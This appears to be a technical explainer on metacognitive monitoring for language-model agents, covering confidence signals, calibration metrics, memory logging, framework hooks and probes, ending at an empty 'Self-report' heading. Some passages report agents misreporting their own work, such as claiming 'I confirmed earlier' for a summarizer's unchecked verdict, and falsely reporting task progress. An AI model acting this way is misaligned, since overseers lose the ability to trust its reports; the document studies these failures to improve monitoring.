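# Metacognitive monitoring in language model agents: recording confidence, memory use and tone, and feeding the record back

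## Monitoring and control in people and in language model agents

Metacognition is the ability to assess one's own thinking and adjust one's behavior accordingly. A student uses it when they notice they haven't understood a page and reread it. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, mostly by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then checking whether the answer is correct. In 1911, the psychologist Henmon concluded that confidence generally rises with accuracy but is not a reliable index of it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, find that later research largely supports this.

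Since about 2023, researchers have tried to build something comparable into language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the practical interest is in agents. A language model agent is a model that plans, calls tools such as a search engine, reads the results and repeats these steps until the task ends. Engineers can add a monitor, a process that collects information about how the agent produces its output. Before the agent sends a reply, the monitor records the model's confidence, the stored memories it used and the tone of the draft. The record can trigger a recheck, a search or a question to the user, and the agent's software can also show it to the model so that later steps take it into account.

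Suppose an agent answers a furniture shop's customers from stored notes. A customer asks whether she can still return a sofa she bought five weeks ago. The agent searches the notes and finds one with a 30-day return period and an undated one with a 60-day period for holiday purchases. It drafts a polite refusal, and nothing in the draft shows that the notes conflict. If a monitor had recorded a confidence of 55% and an undated note among the sources, a simple rule could have held the refusal back while the agent looked up the current policy or asked for the date of purchase. If the record had shown 97% and a single current note, the agent should have sent the reply, since every extra search takes time and costs money.

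### How an agent produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. If the sofa reply starts with "No", that may be because "No" had a probability of 0.62 and "Yes" had 0.31.

Token probabilities are a natural place to look for doubt. But they describe which text is likely to come next, and a false statement can be very likely text. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, define two quantities for multiple-choice questions that make the gap visible. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is the concentration of the probabilities, whichever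 option they favor:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and $M$ is the number of options. If the model puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of three others, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. The probabilities can therefore be concentrated even when the model doesn't know the answer.

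A language model turns input text into token probabilities by computing activations, which are internal numerical states, layer by layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in the activations that tend to accompany errors. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared confidence signals and could probe the five open models, but for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the only available signal was the confidence the models wrote when asked.

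The text a model can see when it produces its next output is its context. Around the model sits ordinary code that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. The harness assembles the context, runs the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and calls the model again. In the sofa case the model writes a short plan and then a search command; the harness runs the search and appends the notes it finds; the model reads them and drafts a reply. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write such a run as a trajectory

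$$\tau = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k)$$

where each $a$ is an action (a model call, a tool call or a control step) and each $o$ is an observation that comes back, with the customer's question as $o_0$. The notation is handy because it shows where trouble can enter. If $a_2$ fetches the wrong note, that note sits in the context at every later step, and the final answer may follow from it quite sensibly. A confidence rating for the last step alone could then be high for a bad reason.

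A context has a limited length, so agents also keep notes in an external memory, and a search copies a few that seem relevant into the context. The agent can therefore fail to answer a question either because the right note doesn't exist or because the search misses it. People also often fail to recall things they have in memory, and psychologists call the judgment that such a memory is there a "feeling of knowing".

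### Two levels, with information flowing both ways

The psychologist John Flavell gave the field much of its vocabulary in the 1970s. He separated metacognitive knowledge, such as knowing that one is bad with names, from metacognitive experiences, such as suddenly feeling while reading that an argument has stopped making sense. Most work on language models cites a later account, *Metamemory* by Nelson and Narens (1990), which divides thinking into an object level that does the task and a meta-level that holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the upward flow of information about the object level's current state, which updates that model. Control is the downward flow by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. Nelson and Narens compare the two to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

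In an agent, the model and its tools do the object-level work. The meta-level might be a second prompt to the same model, another model, or a few lines of code that apply a threshold.

Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An agent works this way if it logs its confidence scores but no rule uses them. An agent that runs every search twice, no matter how clear the first result is, has control without monitoring. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, judges that AI research has made most of its progress on detecting errors and very little on regulating how much effort a system uses.

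A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on the control attached to it. Shakarian cites a system that turns word problems into equations and passes suspect cases to a stronger model. Fewer than half of the cases it flagged were wrong (a precision of 0.488), yet its final accuracy was 0.877. A false alarm in this system does little harm because it only causes one unnecessary call to the stronger model. Conversely, a detector may spot errors very accurately and still bring no improvement, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one.

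The human evidence gives a good reason not to take monitoring at face value. In one experiment by Nelson and a colleague, college students studied each item for as long as they liked, with instructions to stop only when they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49%. The students did exercise control, since they chose when to stop, but they stopped far too early. (Each item had a single study session, so the figure may not carry over to people who come back to material repeatedly.)

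One explanation, from the psychologist Asher Koriat, is that people infer what they know from whatever cues come to mind rather than reading their memories directly. These cues can mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the ease with which people process something often goes with being right, but in hurried reasoning it produces an illusion of correctness. Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports the way an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need study. They add that even imperfect reports matter, because a system may use them to control its own behavior. It seems right to treat a language model's written confidence the same way, as an output whose value needs to be measured.

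### Feeling of knowing and judgment of learning

Nelson and Narens sort monitoring judgments by what the person is judging and when. A feeling of knowing is a judgment about whether the person knows an item they cannot currently recall, and whether they would remember it on a later test. People can judge whether they will be able to recall an answer in less time than it takes to recall it, as when a quiz show contestant presses the buzzer before having the answer ready. A judgment of learning predicts whether the person will later recall an item they can recall now. Nelson and Narens call confidence in an answer already given a retrospective judgment. Feelings of knowing and judgments of learning do not correlate highly with each other, so being good at one is little evidence of being good at the other.

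Language model papers have taken over the names and changed the meanings. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the term for a judgment of whether the model can answer a question at all. They ask the model whether it can answer correctly and compute

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

so that probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a score of 0.75. No failed attempt at recall comes into it, and Fu and colleagues state plainly that their training objective does not reproduce the human process.

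The shift in the meaning of "judgment of learning" is more confusing. Kale uses the term for the model's confidence in an answer it has just produced, which Nelson and Narens would call retrospective confidence. Other researchers keep the psychological sense and test whether models can predict their own later memory performance, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026). Two papers on "judgments of learning" in language models can therefore measure different things. "Pre-answer confidence" and "post-answer confidence" are plainer names for Kale's two measures.

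When a model is asked to rate its confidence matters because more text is available after an answer than before it. Yax and colleagues ask beforehand, reasoning that a later rating would partly reflect whether the model can verify an answer in front of it. Fu and colleagues had one model write out solutions to mathematics problems and asked it the yes/no question at successive points. The scores drifted toward 0 or 1 as the solution grew. This shows that the model became more certain, but not that its later scores were more often right, because the scores were compared with the model's own final yes or no. For the furniture shop, a low rating before the answer could prompt a search, while a rating afterwards could stop the drafted refusal.

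### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of the quality of a confidence signal. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If a model gives ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and seven are right, there is one bin and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. But ten answers is a small sample, and a model that is right 90% of the time would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

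The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers, so lower is better. In the same example, the seven right answers contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each. The total is 2.50, which gives a score of 0.25 when divided by the ten answers.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

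| Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90%; 7 of 10 right | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 70%; 7 of 10 right | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong; 6 of 10 right | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The model that always outputs 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to an agent deciding which answers to recheck, because it gives every answer the same confidence. The last row, adapted from an example in Fleming and Lau, has terrible calibration, but rechecking every answer below 85% would catch all the errors and nothing else. The Brier score does not reflect this advantage. Someone with the same six right answers who said 60% every time would score 0.24, slightly better than the last row.

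Which measure matters depends on the use. A rule that sends the least certain tenth of replies to a human needs only a good ranking. A shop that weighs the cost of a wrong refusal against the cost of a phone call needs probabilities that match how often the answers are right. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. If the ranking is sound, someone with enough past answers can work out that the answers this model marks "80%" are wrong and relabel them, but relabeling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same number.

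AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the system is no better at judging itself. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, in which d′ measures how well an observer tells two alternatives apart, in units of signal relative to noise. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually seen. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2.0 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. A ratio above 1 means the ratings reflect information that did not go into the answer. The method suits two-choice tasks and, as Liu and colleagues point out, is hard to extend to free-form text, which is most of what agents write.

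### What counts as metacognition

Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model comments on its output and revises it. Others use it for an evaluation of competence based on internal representations, for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, or for the ability to maintain performance by switching strategies. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) complains that the field borrows terms from cognitive science without the formal frameworks that made them precise.

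The label therefore explains little about a system. Three questions are more useful: what the system monitors, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the result changes what the system does next. An agent instructed to reflect on its draft and improve it does change its behavior, but the second draft might be better merely because the model had more text to work from, so it is unclear what, if anything, the agent monitored. The confidence score that is logged but never used has the opposite problem, since its accuracy may be well documented but it makes no difference to any customer.

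It is often hard to tell whether a model that doesn't control its answers is still monitoring them. Cacioli asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, which Cacioli takes to be consistent with monitoring without control. However, a model with no monitoring would have behaved the same way. Distinguishing the two would require another signal from the same models, such as token probabilities or a probe, that separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

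## What a monitor can record, and at what point

A monitor can record only what exists when it runs. In the sofa case, the harness can prompt the model for a confidence rating before the agent has done anything, but it can't record the tone of the refusal until the model has written it. Engineers can interrupt an agent at five points.

| Point | Confidence | Memory use | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning | A forecast from the question | Nothing yet, unless the harness has already searched | Only the customer's tone |
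| During generation | Token probabilities and activations, if accessible | The notes in the context | The words so far |
| Finished draft, not yet sent | A rating of an actual answer | A comparison of draft and notes | The whole reply |
| Before a tool call | A rating of the proposed action | The search query, if the tool is a search | Only if the tool sends text to someone |
| After the tool's result | A revised rating | IDs and scores of the notes found | Nothing new |

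Each model call ends in either a tool command or a draft reply, so an agent may pass the last two recording points many times before it has a reply to send.

### The five points in practice

When a model assesses itself before planning, it is forecasting how the task will go. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to assess themselves before, during and after 100 simulated household tasks. The models generally expected near-complete success beforehand, and all eight judged the outcome more accurately afterward. Yet their confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones about as well before the task (AUROC 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model) as after it (0.69 to 0.86). An early confidence rating therefore seems worth recording, even if the forecast it accompanies is often wrong.

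The early question can be about something other than confidence, such as effort. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let models decline hard questions after reflecting on different aspects of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of the questions it answered right after reflecting on its confidence, and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%, although its early ratings helped predict which answers would be right.

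During generation, token probabilities and activations are available for every token, so a monitor could in principle stop a reply halfway. Tone is harder to judge from part of a reply. "Unfortunately, the return period has passed" sounds curt until the next sentence offers store credit. Memory use is also hard to judge early, since the model may not use a stored note until its last sentence.

A monitor can first check all three signals when the draft is finished. But chat products often stream text, showing each piece to the customer as the model writes it, so the customer may read a sentence before the monitor can stop it. If a reply takes six seconds to write and two to check, holding it back means the customer waits eight seconds to see any text. A shop could hold back only refusals and promises of money and stream everything else, but the agent would then have to identify which kind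 of reply it is about to write.

Before a tool call, the monitor can record the proposed action and its inputs. This is the last chance to stop an irreversible action, such as a refund. If the tool sends an email, the text is effectively still a draft, so the tone check belongs here. But ratings of single calls can miss problems that arise from how calls are combined. Upreti and colleagues point out that an agent can combine tools well and still overlook unreliable combinations.

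After the call, the harness has the tool's output, and the model can rate whether the step worked. The models in Yang and colleagues' study rated steps poorly. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, for instance by dropping an object the agent was holding. The models recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed losses of earlier progress. In one run, a piece of bread had fallen to the floor, and the model inferred with 88% confidence from its empty hand that it had finished eating. Such mistakes also affected the models' forecasts. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the completion level it predicted rose by 30.6 percentage points on average, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3. A monitor should therefore store the tool's output next to the model's interpretation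 of it.

### Assessing a task before starting it

Many systems that check their own work write an answer first and verify it afterward. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, argue that this is too late. They cite research in which a poor opening cost models nearly 20% in accuracy, with almost no recovery through later checks. Their framework adds an assessment of the task before generation. It turns the theories of Flavell and of Nelson and Narens into algorithms, one of which divides effort among items in inverse proportion to the initial rating of each:

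$$r_j = R \cdot \frac{1/c_j}{\sum_k 1/c_k}$$

Here $R$ is the total effort and $c_j$ is the rating for item $j$. With ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, the first item gets 75% of the effort. Awkwardly, the rule gives nearly all the effort to an item the model has almost no chance of getting right. Oh and Gobet ran no experiments.

Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, tested monitoring based on Flavell's theory of metacognition on 659 grade-school math problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model first rates a problem's difficulty $d$ from 0 to 1 without solving it, then picks one of 20 strategies. It solves the problem with a budget of $400 + 400d$ tokens and a temperature (the randomness in choosing tokens) of $0.3 + 0.2d$. It then scores its solution on coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. Low scores raise the difficulty rating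 for the next round, and the process stops when the average score reaches 0.85 or after three rounds.

Oh compared this with two methods that skip the first assessment. Self-Refine drafts, criticizes and revises. Self-Verification writes three candidate solutions and checks them by working backward.

| Method | Right answers | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 75.42% | 1.3 | 9.60 s |
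| Self-Refine | 68.44% | 2.0 | 6.98 s |
| Self-Verification | 67.07% | 1.2 | 7.52 s |

The lead over Self-Refine is 46 problems, more than luck in choosing the problems would usually produce, though Oh did not repeat the runs. A bigger problem is that the test doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. Other researchers had used GPT-4 to compile the 20 strategies from the same collection of problems, and the other methods had no such list. The list might explain most of the gain. Testing this would require running the procedure with the strategies but without the difficulty rating.

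### Measured, self-reported and inferred entries

Each entry in the record comes from one of three sources. Software collects some entries directly, such as token probabilities, activations and search logs. The model reports others when asked, and a second model infers the rest from the text.

Measured entries are reliable, but only about something narrow. A search score of 0.91 shows how well a note matched the query, but not whether the draft relies on it. A probe's verdict is only partly measured, because the step from the activations to "probably wrong" is a learned guess. The reliability of an inferred entry depends on the information available to the second model. For example, the monitor in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) compares an agent's current step with entries distilled from past runs, each built from the user's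 query, the agent's reasoning, its action and the tool's response.

The record should name the source of each entry because agents lose track of where information came from. When a context fills up, the harness may replace older text with a summary. In runs analyzed in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), coding agents mistook a summarizer's verdicts for their own conclusions and defended them. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something only the summarizer had claimed. The paper compares this to choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and the person then justifies the one they never made. Agents more often marked old claims as needing verification when a method labeled what someone had said separately from what someone had checked. In the shop, an agent could treat an unlabeled entry reading "return period: 30 days" as an established fact a few steps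 later.

A monitor can't read activations through a closed commercial interface, as was the case in Kale's comparison, and often can't read token probabilities either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the lack of access to Claude's probabilities as one reason to use self-reports. These limits mainly affect how the shop can measure confidence. It can still log retrieved notes with any model, because its own harness runs the searches, and it can use a second model to judge the tone of any text. It is uncertain how much the shop loses without the other signals. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from activations beat token probabilities on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, but the three open models it tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

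### Hooks, middleware and telemetry

Agent frameworks let engineers interrupt a run through hooks, functions that the framework calls at fixed points. Middleware is a component that bundles these hooks. LangChain's *Custom middleware* documents hooks before and after the whole run and each model call, plus wrappers around each model call and tool call. A confidence monitor could use the hook after the model call to request a rating and write it into the agent's state. If the rating is too low, the hook can send the agent back to the model or end the run.

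LangChain runs the "after" hooks in reverse order, so the component listed first receives the reply last, after the others have had a chance to change it. A monitor meant to record what the customer will read should therefore be listed first. If a wrapper repeats a model call, LangChain discards the state updates from the earlier attempts, and the ratings of rejected drafts may be lost with them. Engineers need those drafts to check whether the monitor rejects the right ones, so the monitor should also write the drafts and their ratings to a separate log.

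Other frameworks have hooks at the remaining points. TanStack's *Middleware* includes a hook that runs on each streamed piece of text. Pydantic lets a hook skip the model call and supply the response itself, which would suit a fixed question such as "What was the date of purchase?" In Anthropic's tools for building agents on its Claude models, a hook that runs before a tool call can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, defer it or change its input. A second hook, which runs after the call, can add text to the result or replace the result before Claude sees it. The shop could use this second hook to put a warning next to the undated note.

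A monitor can have hooks installed without producing a useful measurement. The monitor in *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, can compute a bias score by comparing how often a user accepts positive and negative suggestions. But in the production system the hooks log only positive and confirming events, so the two rates can't be compared, and no code calls the bias computation.

Engineers also need common names for what they log. OpenTelemetry, an open project, standardizes these names for software in general, and its *Gen AI* lists fields for language models. These fields include the search query, the ID and score of each document found, the inputs and results of tool calls, the number of tokens used for reasoning and the time until the first streamed piece arrives. None is specifically for confidence or tone. An engineer could record both in the general evaluation fields, which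 hold a name, a score, a label and an explanation, but would need a custom field for the origin of each value. The engineer would also need to document the scale because, as OpenTelemetry notes, a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

These names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release by August 21.

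### A sample record

Here is what a monitor might store for the sofa refusal. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Finished draft, not yet sent | Measured |
| Forecast before planning | 0.80 | Self-reported |
| Confidence in the draft | 0.55 | Self-reported |
| Probability of "No" as first word | 0.62 | Measured |
| Notes retrieved | General returns, score 0.91, March 2026; holiday returns, score 0.87, undated | Measured |
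| Note behind the draft | General returns | Inferred |
| Conflict between notes | Yes | Inferred |
| Tone | Polite, firm | Inferred |
| Action | Hold the draft; ask for the purchase date | Measured |
| Outcome | Blank until known | Measured later |

The recorded point shows what the other entries refer to. Without it, a reader could not tell whether 0.55 was a forecast or a rating of the draft. The drop from 0.80 to 0.55 suggests that something in the notes lowered the model's confidence, though a model may also give different numbers just because the harness asked twice. The probability of "No" applies only to that word. A model about to refuse might also start with "Unfortunately", and that possibility lowers the probability of "No" without making the refusal less certain.

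The search log shows that both notes reached the model and that one has no date. The next entry is weaker evidence because it is a second model's guess, based on the wording, about which note the draft follows. The conflict entry is probably the most useful. If the shop stored return periods as numbers, a line of ordinary code could produce that entry more reliably than a model. The tone entry gives no warning, because a mistaken refusal can be polite.

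The action shows what was done in response to the record. The outcome stays blank until someone knows whether the customer was entitled to a return. The outcome is easy to leave out, but the shop needs it to work out how often drafts rated 0.55 are right.

### The Metacognitive State Vector

The system that comes closest to recording all three signals is the Metacognitive State Vector. Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*, proposed it for groups of language models that work on a question together. Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu, in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*, built a demonstration in 2026. Each model in the group has five scores from 0 to 100, and each score is a weighted sum:

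$$
\begin{aligned}
ER &= \textstyle\sum_i \epsilon_i v_i \\
CE &= \alpha_1 F_{\text{logic}} + \alpha_2 F_{\text{facts}} + \alpha_3 F_{\text{context}} \\
EM &= \omega_1 K_{\text{knowledge}} + \omega_2 H_{\text{history}} + \omega_3 C_{\text{cue}} \\
CI &= \delta_1 D_{\text{internal}} + \delta_2 D_{\text{sources}} + \delta_3 D_{\text{time}} \\
PI &= \beta_1 C_{\text{consequences}} + \beta_2 U_{\text{urgency}} + \beta_3 I_{\text{scope}}
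\end{aligned}
$$

Emotional response ($ER$) averages the intensities $v_i$ of several emotions. Correctness evaluation ($CE$) combines logical consistency, factual accuracy and fit with the context. Experiential matching ($EM$) measures similarity to a knowledge base and to past responses, and the 2026 version also measures how familiar the prompt is. Conflicting information ($CI$) measures contradictions within a response, between sources and over time. Problem importance ($PI$) combines consequences, urgency and scope. The weights vary with the context. A plain weighted sum can hide a serious fault. For example, with equal weights, a reply that scores 80 for logic, 90 for fit and 40 for facts still gets 70 for correctness.

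The scores decide between a fast mode and a deliberate one, which the papers name System 1 and System 2 after a theory in psychology. The process has five phases:

1. Each model assesses the query and produces its own five scores.
2. An assignment algorithm gives the models different roles, such as domain expert or critic.
3. The system compares the combined scores with thresholds and picks a mode.
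4. In fast mode, one model answers or several answer in parallel. In deliberate mode they take turns, for example expert, critic, evaluator and synthesizer, and each reads what came before.
5. The system merges the contributions, giving more weight to some models according to their scores.

*METIS*, the project's web page, lists low confidence, high conflict and emotional content as triggers for the deliberate mode. (The 2025 paper has low values of an "uncertainty signal", $1 - CE$, trigger it. That looks like a slip, since low uncertainty means high correctness.)

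For deliberate mode, Courchaine and colleagues weight each model's scores by its correctness score, so the most confident model counts most. In the 2025 paper's example, three models have correctness scores of 30, 90 and 25. Their plain average is 48, but the weighted average is 66. If the most confident model is overconfident, the weighting makes the whole group look more confident than it should.

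The scores also determine how strongly each model influences its neighbors. Courchaine and colleagues suggest that a very uncertain model might have a "quieter voice". But with the sample weights from 2025, the model with correctness 30 and conflict 80 and the model with correctness 90 and conflict 20 both have an influence of 0.996 out of 1. This happens because the formula adds the two scores, even though doubt lowers correctness and raises conflict.

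None of this has been tested for accuracy yet. The demonstration is about 1,500 lines of Python and runs Llama 3.2, an open model, on a laptop. Its scores are the models' self-reports, not measurements of the components in the formulas, and Courchaine and colleagues leave validating each dimension to future work. Since Llama 3.2's weights are public, they could have compared the self-reports with token probabilities or activations, but they show only three queries. "What is the capital of California?" stays in fast mode, while a question about how the fast Fourier transform works and one about whether people use 10% of their brains switch to deliberate mode. These choices are sensible, but three examples can't show whether the scores track errors or whether deliberate answers are better. Sethi and colleagues describe the framework as a way to allocate resources and improve answers, and do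 not claim that it demonstrates metacognition in the human sense.

The match with confidence, memory and tone is also loose. Correctness evaluation corresponds to confidence, but experiential matching measures resemblance to past material without identifying which notes the model used in an answer. The models assess the query in the first phase, before any reply exists, so the emotional score can reflect a customer's anger but not a curt refusal by the model. There is also little reason to expect such a score to help find wrong answers. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that self-ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance barely predicted errors, while ratings of effort and ability generally predicted them at least as well as confidence did.

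No later system appears to measure and test all three signals, but two systems each cover two of them. *PsychoAgent* (2026) logs the IDs of the memories it retrieves, together with scores that take emotional significance into account. Ranking memories this way raised the retrieval of critical ones by 0.433 and lowered similarity to the query by 0.011, compared with an otherwise identical version. The test had only three scenarios, and every version could write a reasonable reply because the prompts already stated the conflict.

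*Drawing on Memory* (2026) describes an agent that bases its confidence on what it finds in memory. The agent can store a fact together with a "scene", a description of the setting in which it learned the fact. If it later finds both, it answers with high confidence. If it finds only the fact, it answers with medium confidence, and if it finds neither, it tells the user that it doesn't have the information. The rating is easy to trace, but it depends on what the agent stored and not on whether the fact is still true, so an outdated return policy stored with a scene would get high confidence.

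## Four ways to estimate a model's confidence

The sample record for the sofa refusal held two confidence figures for the same draft. The probability of the word "No" was 0.62, and the model's own rating was 0.55. Engineers can also estimate confidence by having the model answer several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by training a probe on its activations. The four methods often give different numbers for the same answer because they estimate different things.

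Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model can only give five replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 |

The model happens to answer "Canberra", which is right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

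### Token probabilities

The cheapest measured signal comes from probabilities that the model computes anyway. The probability of a whole reply $x$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. In the notation of *Semantic Energy* (2025):

$$p(x \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, q)$$

If the model writes "Canberra" as "Can" (probability 0.21) followed by "berra" (0.95), the probability that it writes exactly this string is the product, 0.20. Computing it requires access to the token probabilities but no extra model call.

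The number is misleading when several wordings share one meaning. The three Canberra replies have a combined probability of 0.60, but each has only 0.20, so "Sydney" is the most likely single reply. Software that always picks the most probable token would answer "Sydney". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with three ways of saying "Paris". They conclude that uncertainty should depend on meaning if correctness does.

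A second problem is that multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probabilities, which gives a typical probability per token. But easy tokens can keep that figure high even when the token that matters has a low probability. Suppose the shop's agent writes "Returns are accepted for 60 days." and the model gives "60" a probability of 0.20 and the other six tokens 0.99 each. The typical probability is 0.79, which hides the model's low confidence in the only fact in the sentence.

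In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues described P(True), a method that avoids the wording problem. The software shows the model the question with a proposed answer and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence estimate. This requires one more call. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also uses a version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, in which the software repeats the prompt and counts how often the model writes "True".

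### Agreement among repeated answers

Software can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. In a 2023 paper, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used majority votes among such answers to improve reasoning accuracy, a method they called self-consistency. The winning answer's share of the votes can also serve as a confidence score. If ten replies matched the table exactly, Canberra would get six votes, Sydney three and Melbourne one, giving Canberra a vote share of 0.60.

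The count works only if the software treats the three Canberra wordings as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar built this step into semantic entropy, also in 2023. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the procedure: sample several replies, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, which a separate model usually judges. The simplest version, as in *HalluScan* (2026), needs only the size of each group $C_k$ and the number of samples $K$:

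$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For groups of six, three and one, this gives

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if no two did. Without the grouping, the five strings would give 1.56 nats, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

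Vote share estimates how likely the model is to give an answer with the same meaning again. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.90 nats, while their vote shares are 0.60 and 0.30. Both measures need only text, so they work with any commercial model, but ten samples take ten calls.

Neither measure can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten replies say "Sydney", the vote share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Liu and colleagues cite research that found high-certainty falsehoods across models and tasks, so such mistakes are probably not rare.

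### A probe on the activations

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each case, for example by whether the model answered correctly. The probe is often a logistic regression. Training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

comes close to the labels, where $h$ is the list of activations. If the weighted sum for the Australia question is 1.1, the probe's output is 0.75. A trained probe adds almost no cost and no model call, but it needs access to the activations and a set of labeled examples.

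A probe estimates whatever its training labels measure. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained one to predict whether statements were true. *Semantic Entropy Probes* used semantic entropy as the label, so that a single pass through the model could replace repeated sampling. Like semantic entropy itself, even a perfect probe of this kind would show high confidence in a mistake the model always repeats.

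A probe may also learn more about the question than about the model. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. On factual questions the probes became useful (AUROC of at least 0.65) about 7% of the way through the model's layers, against 28% for math problems. But in 9 of the 11 factual tests, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the early result may not mean that the model has already registered whether it can recall the fact. At their best depth the probes beat the word classifier in all 11 tests, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81, though choosing the best of 21 depths afterward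 favors the probes.

This helps explain why a probe can fail outside its training data. If the hard questions in training were mostly about small countries, the probe may have learned to predict correct answers for questions about well-known ones. It would then predict a correct answer to the Australia question even for a model that always answers "Sydney". An agent's tool calls differ even more from trivia questions, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict which actions are correct in long tool-using runs.

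### Self-report

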